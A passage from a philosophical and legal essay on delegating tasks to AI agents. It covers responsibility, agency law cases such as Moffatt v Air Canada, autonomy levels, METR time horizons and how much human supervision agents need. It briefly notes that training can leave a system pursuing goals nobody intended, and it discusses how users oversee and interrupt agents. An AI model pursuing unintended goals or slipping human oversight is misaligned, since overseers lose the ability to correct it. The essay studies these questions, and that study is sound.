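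Johnson and Noorman's most important claim is that people who delegate to other people generally hand over both tasks and responsibility, while people who delegate to artefacts hand over only tasks. A traffic light does what a police officer used to do with hand signals, and its engineers built it to express the same intentions. Johnson and Noorman still say that the light and the officer "are not morally the same", and Johnson and Keith Miller had already argued that treating them as equivalent would reduce morality to function. An officer who waves a lorry into the path of a cyclist has to explain herself, and we may blame her. If a traffic light shows green to both roads at a junction, we look for whoever installed or maintained it.

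The same asymmetry appears in how we describe failures. If a clock's hands spin backwards, we say that it is malfunctioning, not that it is irresponsible, and we blame the people who made it. When more complicated machines fail, investigators look for a bug, poor training, or conditions that the developers failed to anticipate.

A person who delegates responsibility to an agent still keeps her own. If an author tells her literary agent to lie to a publisher, they are both to blame. A human delegate, unlike an artefact, is an additional person who can answer for what happens, although an artefact's makers may have to answer for how they made it. On this interpretation of delegation, a manager who replaces an employee with a program has one fewer person to share the blame with.

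To support the asymmetry, Johnson and Noorman say that we delegate responsibility to people because people can negotiate with us about goals and strategies, use their judgement where no rigid rule applies, and explain their decisions afterwards. They say that artefacts, by contrast, follow "well-defined rules and protocols", and their behaviour may vary only in ways that people don't care about. For example, the speed of a clock's hands may vary by milliseconds without anyone noticing.

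### Open-ended instructions

The premise about variation was already doubtful for trading bots, since a bot's owner cares which trades it makes. It is even harder to defend for the AI agents that companies have built on language models. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, begins with OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Kolt then considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction specifies a goal and a budget, but not what to sell, whether some ways of making money are off limits, when to ask for consent, or whether the AI agent may pass some of the work to another agent.

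Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, distinguish AI agents from earlier software by the range of their possible responses. An older program, such as a stock-trading system, has a finite set of responses that someone could in principle list, even if there are too many to test. An AI agent that runs on a language model can respond with anything that someone could say in a natural language, so there is no obvious limit on the actions it might produce.

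They mention an experiment in which Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop that sold food and drink from a fridge. Claude turned down an offer that would have given it a 567 per cent markup, began hoarding tungsten cubes, and sold some items at a loss. Anthropic cared about these choices, but it is hard to identify a rule or protocol that Claude broke.

Johnson and Noorman wrote that the *client* defines the tasks so that the artefact behaves according to rules. A language model does follow well-defined rules, in that it is a computer program that performs calculations, but these aren't the kind of rules they had in mind. Someone who types "Plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora", one of Desai and Riedl's examples, has not defined a protocol for choosing hotels.

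Open-ended tasks also make it harder to say what counts as a malfunction. We can tell that a clock is wrong because there is a correct time. Desai and Riedl point out that even a self-driving car has no complete specification of success. It could take the fastest route, the shortest route, or one that avoids tolls. Safety alone isn't enough, because a car that never left the garage would be safe but useless. Computer scientists use the term *value alignment problem* for the gap between what people want and the objective they specify. If an AI agent books a cheap hotel next to a building site, it may have followed the user's instructions exactly, and an engineer who examined it might find nothing to repair. We would say that a human travel agent who did this had misunderstood or hadn't thought, and it is tempting to say the same about the program.

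So Johnson and Noorman's premise is false of these systems. This weakens their argument for the asymmetry, although the asymmetry itself may still hold. An AI agent can now do some of what they thought set human delegates apart, such as asking whether you would prefer a hotel near the beach, suggesting a cheaper week, and revising the plan when you object. If the ability to negotiate about goals were enough for responsibility, we would have a reason to start delegating responsibility to software.

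But our practice has not changed in this way. Desai and Riedl describe a company founder who used AI tools to write advertisements and deal with customers. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. One case doesn't establish a general practice, but he treated the software's mistakes as his own to put right, and it is hard to imagine him expecting the software to make amends.

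A literary agent who telephones her client for clarification before accepting an offer may be protecting herself, because she will have to answer for a wrong decision. An AI agent can reduce the chance of a mistake by asking for clarification, but it has no reputation or licence to lose.

The asymmetry therefore still describes what people do, but it needs a better justification than a comparison between clocks and literary agents. Johnson and Noorman have one. They think responsibility requires moral autonomy, and a program's flexibility in choosing a hotel doesn't show that it can choose freely and for moral reasons. If they are wrong about moral autonomy, their point about rules and protocols can no longer support the asymmetry.

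### Programs in the law of agency

Human agents can change their principals' legal position, so lawyers have had to decide how far to take the analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship, which means roughly that the agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents.

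In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, applies this definition to the internet. One of her cases, *Batzel v. Smith*, concerned a website operator who published an e-mail accusing a woman of possessing looted paintings. The woman also sued a commercial sponsor that had given the operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent, because the sponsor had no right to control what he published. It did not matter that the sponsor may have expected to benefit. This supports the earlier doubt about emergency braking, since the law also distinguishes benefiting someone from acting for them.

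DeMott says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because it is not a person that can hold rights and have obligations. Corporations and children are persons in this sense, and a child can even bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make on his own account. The law therefore excludes programs because they lack personhood, not because they lack intelligence. It treats a program as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, likewise reads the Restatement as separating persons from "mere instrumentalities".

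American legislation on electronic commerce uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can initiate or respond to transactions without an individual reviewing them. But according to the official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, such a program is a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. It is therefore not an agent in the sense used in agency law.

The difference affects who is liable. Suppose a delivery driver abandons his route to visit a friend and injures someone on the way. Lawyers call this a "frolic", and his employer may escape liability because he was acting outside the scope of his employment. DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to an employee on a frolic. Even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated what it did, the consequences for the user are the same as when any other equipment fails. DeMott's point is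 close to Johnson and Noorman's distinction between malfunction and irresponsibility, and it shows that denying agency to programs can deprive their users of a defence that an employer might have.

An article in Communications of the ACM disagrees with this approach and argues that the law should treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect the people who use and deal with them. This might protect a user, who could argue that a program had exceeded its authority. But if the user escaped liability, a customer who had relied on the program might have to bear the loss, with a claim only against software that owns nothing.

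### Two court cases

If a program is only an instrument, it cannot know anything on its user's behalf. This mattered in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a programming error, another trader's program accepted offers from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's agreement, and B2C2 sued.

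Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. Roughly, a contract may be invalid if one party made a fundamental mistake and the other knew about it. The doctrine is harder to apply here than when two people haggle over a painting, because no human was considering either side of the trade when the programs made it.

The four judges in the majority decided in favour of B2C2. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that they were considering "deterministic" algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that, under the majority's test, a contract is open to challenge if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's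 offer, and acted to take advantage of this. The trial judge had looked only at the programmer's state of mind when writing the software, but the majority extended the period up to the moment of the contract. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that they found B2C2 had not had the required knowledge.

Judge Mance disagreed. He would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred, and he thought it did not matter when the error came to light.

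The majority's approach makes sense where a programmer has chosen how the program will set its prices. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent based on a language model. The model's developers may never have thought about cryptocurrency trading, and the user may have typed only that she wanted a profit. It isn't clear whose knowledge a court should examine, or whether it would find that the developers or the user knew anything relevant. Mance's test seems easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the transaction.

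In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to pay. The airline argued, in the tribunal's words as quoted by Desai and Riedl, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

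This defence was strange even if the chatbot was an agent, because companies are often liable for what their human representatives tell customers. To avoid liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be independent enough to take responsibility away from the company. Johnson and Noorman's asymmetry explains why that would be unacceptable. The airline had delegated the task of answering questions, but it could not have delegated responsibility for the answers, because the chatbot was not someone who could bear it.

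### What lawyers now take from the analogy

Recent legal scholars use the analogy more cautiously than the airline did. Kolt draws on agency law and on economists' work about the problems that arise when one person relies on another. Agents often know more than their principals, have discretion about what to do, and may be disloyal. People usually manage these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will be enough for AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

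Desai and Riedl agree that agency law does not apply directly to software. They treat the law as a "specification", a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to find solutions suited to computers. For instance, people control a human agent's authority partly by threatening to dismiss or sue her. A program, however, usually reaches other companies' systems through an *application programming interface* (API), which accepts only certain kinds of request. If a shop's API offers no way to order more than ten pizzas, an AI agent cannot order a thousand through it, whatever its user typed. Desai and Riedl complain that Kolt's proposals either leave out such solutions or are too vague for engineers to use.

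They take Johnson and Noorman's warning seriously, using the human relationship to find out what could go wrong without supposing that the program has entered into one. But an API is better at limiting what an AI agent can do than at ensuring that it does the right thing within those limits. The AI agent running Anthropic's shop had to be able to order stock, and a system that allows this may also allow it to order the wrong stock, such as tungsten cubes.

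### More than one principal

Acting on someone's behalf is clearest when there is one principal with one aim, but many artefacts serve several people. Johnson and Noorman say that a traffic light performs its task both for the authorities who installed it and for the people who encounter it. This usually causes no difficulty, because everyone wants to avoid a collision. But a driver waiting at a red light on an empty road may wonder in what sense it is acting for her.

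Commercial software produces more serious conflicts. Air Canada's customer wanted advice on paying less, but the airline, which provided the chatbot, stood to gain if he paid more. Similarly, a company might offer a free shopping agent and take a commission from certain sellers. The user wants the best product, while the company wants her to choose one that earns it a commission. Johnson and Powers raised a similar problem by asking whether a program could determine when to give information about its client to a government or a marketing company.

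Human agents face such conflicts too, but a lawyer can recognize one and refuse to act for the second client. The shopping agent's developers may have settled the conflict before the user typed anything, and she may not know how. Johnson's triad helps us list the people involved, but it doesn't rank their interests. Even if the program acts on the user's behalf, we still need to ask what happens when her interests and the company's diverge.

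### Acts that nobody authorized

Agents sometimes do things that no principal wanted. When a human agent does this, the first legal question is whether she had actual authority. She had it if she reasonably believed, from what the principal had communicated, that the principal wanted her to act as she did. A literary agent who accepts a low offer because she misread her client's e-mail may have had actual authority, depending on whether her reading was reasonable. If a program has no beliefs, we cannot apply this test to it.

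The law also recognizes apparent authority, which depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of the principal's conduct. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company's agent had authority to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he offered the singers unconditional fees. The court held that the company had to pay. Unconditional fees were normal in the music business, so the singers had no reason to suspect that the agent's authority was limited.

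This reasoning is easier to extend to machines, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. A company that puts a chatbot on its website and invites customers to ask about fares gives them a reason to rely on the answers. But in another of DeMott's cases, a seller of railway cars lost over $115,000 to a man whose e-mail address contained another company's name. The court said that the address alone did not show that he could make purchases for that company, because otherwise even a night watchman with an e-mail account could bind it to a contract. Similarly, a customer who persuades a furniture shop's chatbot to sell him the building should not expect the sale to bind the shop.

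These rules help courts decide who bears a loss, but they don't establish whether the machine was acting on anyone's behalf. Desai and Riedl imagine a business owner whose sales software mistakenly sells a product for half its value. Selling was its task, but nobody wanted it to sell at that price. If we say that it acted for the owner, we credit her with a decision she didn't make. But if it didn't act for her, it seems to have stopped being her agent just when we most needed to explain what it did. A human agent who made the same sale would still be the owner's agent, and we could say that the agent had exceeded their authority. For software, we may have to fall back on the causal sense and say only that it caused the sale.

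### Who owes loyalty

Human agents owe their principals loyalty. An estate agent who secretly buys a client's house for himself at a low price wrongs her, even if he completes the paperwork perfectly. Riedl and Desai argued in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer science has well-developed ideas about making an agent do what someone wants and no more, but has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties. In their 2026 article they propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest.

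Developers could usefully train a travel agent program to tell users about commissions, to avoid favouring hotels that pay them, and to keep users' plans confidential. But a program that behaves as a loyal person would does not *owe* anyone loyalty just because it behaves that way. A human agent has her own interests, and by accepting the role she undertakes to put her client's first. If she breaks that undertaking, the client can reproach her and demand compensation. A program has not undertaken anything, at least on the legal view that it is an instrument.

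If the travel program steers users towards hotels that pay its developer, the developer has betrayed them. The duty of loyalty therefore has to fall on the company that makes or runs the program. This is less reassuring than having a loyal human agent, because the company's interests may conflict with the user's.

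## The third sense in engineering: working without human control

An artefact has operational autonomy if it works without immediate human control, as the thermostat in Johnson's refrigerator does while everyone in the house is asleep. A self-driving car has it too, and so does an AI agent that fixes a piece of software while its user is at lunch. But someone who calls a machine autonomous may have any of three kinds of independence in mind:

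- *Independence from intervention*: no human is acting on the machine at the moment.
- *Independence from instruction*: no human has specified each step it takes.
- *Independence in goals*: no human has set the goal it works towards.

The thermostat is independent only of intervention, because engineers fixed its rule and someone chose the temperature. A program that suggests the next sentence of a letter is independent of instruction but not of intervention. Nobody specified what it should suggest after "Dear Mrs Hughes", but a person accepts or rejects every suggestion. An AI agent that books a holiday in Bora Bora may be independent of both, although its user chose the goal.

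### Porter's three dimensions

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy, which are independence from human intervention, from human oversight and from explicit instruction. A machine can, for example, complete its whole task without intervention while a person watches it constantly. All three dimensions come in degrees, so we learn little about a machine if we are told only that it is autonomous.

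Two of her invented cases show why oversight needs its own dimension. In one, a self-driving car takes Jacinta all the way to the supermarket while she pays it little attention. In the other, a care home robot helps an elderly man, Tom, to stand up while a carer watches. Both machines are highly independent of intervention, but the robot is less independent of oversight.

Oversight matters because nobody can intervene effectively without paying attention. When a child runs into the road, Jacinta's car signals her to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child. Porter adds that people find watching a machine for long periods exhausting and tend to overestimate its accuracy.

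How independent a system is from instruction depends on how engineers built it. For older AI programs, such as early ones for medical diagnosis, engineers wrote out the rules that lead from input to output. In machine learning, they choose a learning algorithm, a goal and a body of data, and the system infers rules from the data. This works for tasks such as recognizing faces, where nobody knows how to write the rules down, but the results can be surprising. In an illustration that Porter quotes, a system assigns an 83 per cent probability that one part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability falls to 26 per cent, although no engineer wrote a rule to produce that change.

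Porter does not include goals among her dimensions. She associates choosing one's own goals with "positive autonomy", an idea she adapts from Isaiah Berlin's account of positive freedom. She thinks today's machines have only "negative autonomy", the absence of outside direction. By contrast, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that Michael Luck and his colleagues treated generating one's own goals as the defining characteristic of autonomy.

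It is not always clear who set a goal. If a user tells an AI agent to make a profit, the agent may settle on selling phone cases and then on finding a cheap supplier. The user chose neither of these intermediate goals, but both serve the one she did choose. A stricter test would be whether a system can adopt an aim that serves no aim its makers or users gave it. Even this test is hard to apply to machine learning, because training may leave a system pursuing something that nobody intended. No human would then have set the goal, but the system wouldn't necessarily have chosen it either.

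### Getting ready and running

Tollon thinks that "autonomous" is the wrong word for today's machines even in the engineering sense. His argument comes from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. Alterman, in *Rethinking Autonomy*, objected to the way AI researchers divide a system's life into a "getting ready" stage, in which people prepare it for its task, and a "running" stage, in which it supposedly works by itself. Tollon's version has five steps:

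1. To call a machine autonomous in the engineering sense is to say that it is independent of human control.
2. People who say this have the running stage in mind.
3. When a running machine encounters an error, people have to take it back to the getting-ready stage, fix it and start it again. Its history is therefore a cycle between the two stages.
4. Any intelligence the machine shows depends on both stages. In Alterman's words, its development is "a joint person–machine practice".
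5. It is therefore unclear where the machine's autonomous states begin and end, and at the level of design the word "autonomous" does not describe it.

Tollon infers that Johnson and Noorman need not worry about people confusing engineering autonomy with moral autonomy, because the engineering term does not refer to anything. He makes an exception for machines that set their own goals and update their own programming, which he expects to exist in the future.

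The first four steps seem mostly right, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Deserving credit for an ability is different from controlling its use. A pilot owes her skill to her instructors, and her airline may send her back to them for more training if she performs badly, but they aren't controlling the plane when she lands it alone.

We can also imagine changing how a machine is developed without changing how it runs. Development is still a joint practice at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, although machines now do more of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these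 would soon become more important. Suppose AI systems eventually design a crane without human help. The crane still has no operational autonomy if a person in the cab moves every lever, whereas a crane designed by people has a good deal if it unloads ships by itself. We therefore can't infer from joint development whether a machine is under human control when it runs.

Perhaps Tollon's conclusion is more modest. He limits it to "the level of design" and allows that "autonomous" may be a suitable word for *describing* systems. If he means only that people are involved in making machines, he is right, but engineers who call a car autonomous are not denying this. This reading also does not resolve Johnson and Noorman's worry about how people describe machines, because a word can mislead people whether or not it refers to anything.

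The exception for future machines suggests that Tollon has a different standard in mind. If a machine must set its own goals to be autonomous, then neither a thermostat nor a self-driving car qualifies, however rarely it goes back for repairs. This would be a simpler argument for his conclusion, but it changes the meaning of "autonomous" from operating without intervention, which is all that Johnson and Noorman's engineering sense requires, to setting one's own goals.

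Alterman himself proposed designing systems that collect information while people use them and adapt to how those people work. "Once a user becomes a part of the running system", he wrote, intelligence "is no longer located in the system alone". This is a better challenge to operational autonomy than the repair cycle, because it concerns what people do while the machine is running. But it applies only when people are part of how the machine runs, as when a user corrects an AI agent every few minutes. It doesn't apply to the thermostat that runs while people sleep upstairs.

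### Learning after release

In the third step, Tollon assumes that people make the changes between runs. According to Porter, this is true of most current systems, which are "offline" because their developers train them and then freeze them before release. An "online" system keeps learning while in use.

The argument fits offline systems fairly well. Developers may stay involved after release by studying how a system behaves, retraining it and issuing a new version, but each version runs without them until they replace it.

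Online learning makes the argument harder to defend, because the system goes through something like Alterman's cycle without an engineer. Porter counts such a system as more independent of instruction for this reason. Tollon could reply that engineers still chose the learning method and the goal, as Johnson said of the program that learns to plant worms. That is correct, but it again concerns where the system's abilities came from.

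A person can contribute to a machine's behaviour without controlling it. Tom's robot adapts its pressure and speed to the preferences of the person it is lifting. One day Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. Tom contributes to what the robot does, both at that moment and through the adjustments it has already made to suit him, but he is not in control of it. If contributing were enough for control, Tom would be in control of the robot while it was injuring him.

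### Tollon's drone

Tollon also gives the example of a military drone sent to strike a target. A human programs the location before take-off, and after that the drone acts autonomously. The people at the location turn out to be civilians instead of terrorists. Tollon says that we would not hold the drone morally responsible, because human error caused the harm. He concludes that a system can be autonomous without being responsible. He is responding directly to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand".

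Tollon calls the drone autonomous, which is surprising because he has just argued that the engineering sense of the word does not refer to anything. He could reply that he is describing the drone and not its design, but then the engineering sense would be useful, since he needs it to state the example.

Tollon's conclusion is correct, but it doesn't count against Johnson and Noorman. As he reports, they deny that operational independence is enough for moral agency. They connect responsibility with moral autonomy, which they think no machine has, so they would expect an unattended drone not to be to blame for a massacre. Tollon accuses Johnson of conflating autonomy with responsibility, but the drone example could show this only if she had said that operational autonomy brings responsibility.

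The example is also weaker than it could be, because the mistake happened before the drone took off. We might not blame a human pilot who received the same coordinates and couldn't check who was there, even though she has as much moral autonomy as anyone else. So our not blaming the drone in this case doesn't show that drones are the wrong kind of thing to blame.

One of Porter's cases avoids this difficulty. An army sends a missile that uses machine learning to find and destroy a terrorist cell's munitions factory. It finds the right building and the explosion kills nobody on the ground, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water, endangering a hundred people. We cannot excuse the missile by saying that someone gave it the wrong address. Porter still doesn't hold it responsible, because she thinks today's systems lack the capacities of a moral agent. That reason would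 apply equally to a missile that a soldier steered by hand.

### Levels of autonomy

For decades, engineers have graded machines by how independently they work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A well-known later scale grades driving automation, from features that support a driver to cars that never need one.

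Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for AI agents based on what the user does in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have *designed* an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | Role of the user | What happens |
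|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The user can edit the agent's plan or take over its tasks. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views. She can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something such as a password or her consent. |
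| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off. |

The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

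Even at level 5, the user made the original request, so the scale doesn't measure independence in goals. It doesn't quite measure independence from people either, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. An agent that waits for another program's approval before every step would have a low level of autonomy even if no human were involved. Anyone who uses the scale to decide on human supervision would need to know whether a person or a program gives the approval.

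They also suggest testing an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increasing the user's involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. This test fits awkwardly with their definition because it seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its ability. If a developer designs an agent to work entirely alone and it does so badly, it will fail the first round and receive a lower level, although nobody designed it to involve a user.

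Bradshaw and colleagues think levels of autonomy are a mistake. They endorse a report in which a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the military to stop debating how to define the levels. People may control some of a mission's many simultaneous functions while machines control others. For example, a drone might fly itself while a human chooses its targets. A single level for the whole drone would hide who chooses the targets, which matters most. This is a strong objection to giving a complex machine one level, but each function could still be graded separately.

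The Defense Science Board's report also stated that no systems are fully autonomous, just as no soldiers are, and that humans supervise all machines to some degree. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, likewise reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, although classifications include them. Whether any system is fully autonomous depends on the definition. If full autonomy means coping with any situation, no person has it either. If it means running without user involvement apart from an off-switch, as at level 5, a very simple program could have it.

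### What METR's time horizons measure

People often cite METR's "time horizons" as evidence of how autonomous AI agents have become. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled human takes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at the figure. It pays professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the curve for the probability of success has the form

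$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The probability is one half where log *t* = *a*/*b*, and that value of *t* is the time horizon.

This calculation doesn't include how long the agent runs or whether anyone supervises it. METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a human would, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. METR (2026) also says that none of its tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a human, so the tests can't show how an agent would behave with a manager who gives it feedback, or whether it would need one.

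Time horizons are imprecise even as a measure of difficulty. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks became hardly any more difficult for the systems as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

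METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the new tests required models to design evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation takes more judgement about what is worth doing than fixing a program does. But METR still set the task, so a model that did well would have shown better judgement but not independence in goals.

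Anthropic tried to measure independence directly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records of customers using its coding agent, Claude Code. The study measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. In January 2026, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and that threshold had nearly doubled in a few months. The increase did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust. These figures cover only one company's product, but they come much closer to measuring operational autonomy than a time horizon does.

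Independence from intervention involves both how much users approve in advance and how often they interrupt. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product create autonomy together, and that it is not a fixed property of a model. This is close to Alterman's view, but it is a reason to measure the autonomy of a running system rather than to give up the word.

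OpenAI uses a measure that combines independence with ability. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of these tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. A task might not count towards this figure because the agent couldn't do it or because someone stepped in unnecessarily. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes people have to correct, so some tasks completed without intervention may have needed it.

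### Deciding how much supervision a machine needs

The concept of operational autonomy is most useful for deciding who should watch a machine, how closely, and when they should be able to stop it. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to manage by itself, from its self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. If people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, they trust it too much. Giving it less wastes some of what it can do. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than they could have handled, and had a large team of engineers control them in detail, because a failure would have been so expensive.

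The rovers also show that the severity of a mistake matters as much as its likelihood. Anthropic used Claude to rate a large sample of agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but it would clearly be a mistake to supervise the routine checks more closely than the chemical handling because they are more autonomous.

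Formally giving people a larger role doesn't always improve supervision. Feng and colleagues worry that users who only approve actions will start approving them without thinking. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Jacinta's case supports it. She was formally able to take control of her car, so a rule requiring only that would not have helped the child.

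We cannot tell from this whether a machine chose its goal, acted for a reason or deserves blame. The people around it may also be to blame, even if they were not controlling it at the time. Jacinta's hands were off the wheel because her car was driving itself when it hit the child. To decide whether she or the manufacturer is to blame, we would have to ask what each knew about the handover and could have done about it.

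## Agency defined by observable behaviour

Whether a machine acted for a reason seems to depend on what goes on inside it, which people often can't find out. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders tried to define agency without settling that question. They give a functional account, in which a system counts as an agent if it behaves in certain observable ways. They allow it to be a moral agent even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality".

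Floridi and Sanders became interested in the subject partly because of computer networks. In *Artificial Evil*, they describe how evils are traditionally divided into moral ones, such as war and torture, which come from human agency, and natural ones, such as earthquakes and floods, which don't. They argue that autonomous software has revealed a hybrid kind of evil. If an unsupervised program destroys someone's files, for example, the loss fits neither category well.

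### Observables and levels

An observable is a feature that someone can record, together with the values it may take, such as a room's temperature in degrees. A level of abstraction is the set of observables under which someone describes a system. Floridi and Sanders imagine three people discussing a car. A collector says that it has had only one owner, a hobby mechanic says that the engine isn't the original one, and an economist says that spare parts are expensive. All three are describing the same car at different levels. One level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all of the other's observables and adds some. (These levels have nothing to do with the levels of autonomy that engineers use to grade machines.)

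A system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or sends output to it, and internal otherwise. The same transition can be internal at one level and external at another. A passenger who watches only the speedometer sees the car's speed rise to 60 miles per hour without any input. If she also watches the driver's foot, she sees the input that produced the change.

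Floridi and Sanders think that something is an agent only relative to a level of abstraction, and that many disputes continue because neither side says which level it is using. They deny that this makes agency a matter of taste. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), they defend levels as a fundamental method for philosophy and hold that we can rank them by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data.

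### From earthquakes to agents

They begin with a very abstract level, at which an agent is anything that initiates a change, produces an effect or exerts power on its surroundings. A man called Jan is an agent at this level, but so is an earthquake, and nothing at this level distinguishes them. Johnson and Noorman's causal sense has the same difficulty once we drop its restriction to artefacts. Floridi and Sanders say that earthquakes can hardly count as agents, so the level must leave out too much. They therefore move to a lower one that includes three criteria:

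- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: the system can change the rules by which it changes its state. It does this through its interactions, so it seems to learn from experience.

A system is an agent at a given level if it meets all three criteria at that level. "Autonomy" here means the ability to change state without a stimulus. A thermostat has operational autonomy but lacks this ability, because it turns the heating on or off only when the temperature changes.

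Floridi and Sanders rejected the first level because they already believed that earthquakes aren't agents, not because of anything in the observables. They then looked for a level that excluded earthquakes. This is a reasonable way to develop a definition, but their opponents can use it too. Someone who is equally sure that a mail filter is not a moral agent can say that the three criteria also leave out too much.

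### A machine made of matchboxes

Their main illustration of adaptability is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position where it might have to move. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made if it lost, doubles those beads if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. Losing moves become rarer, and after enough games the machine never loses.

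Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we observe. Someone who watches one game sees it respond to moves but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of choosing moves improve, so at this level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's instructions sees that the instructions never change. The operator always draws a bead and adjusts the boxes according to the result. At this level, Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

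The difference is easier to see in symbols. The tournament spectator observes a rule that takes a position to a move,

$$\text{move} = f(\text{position}),$$

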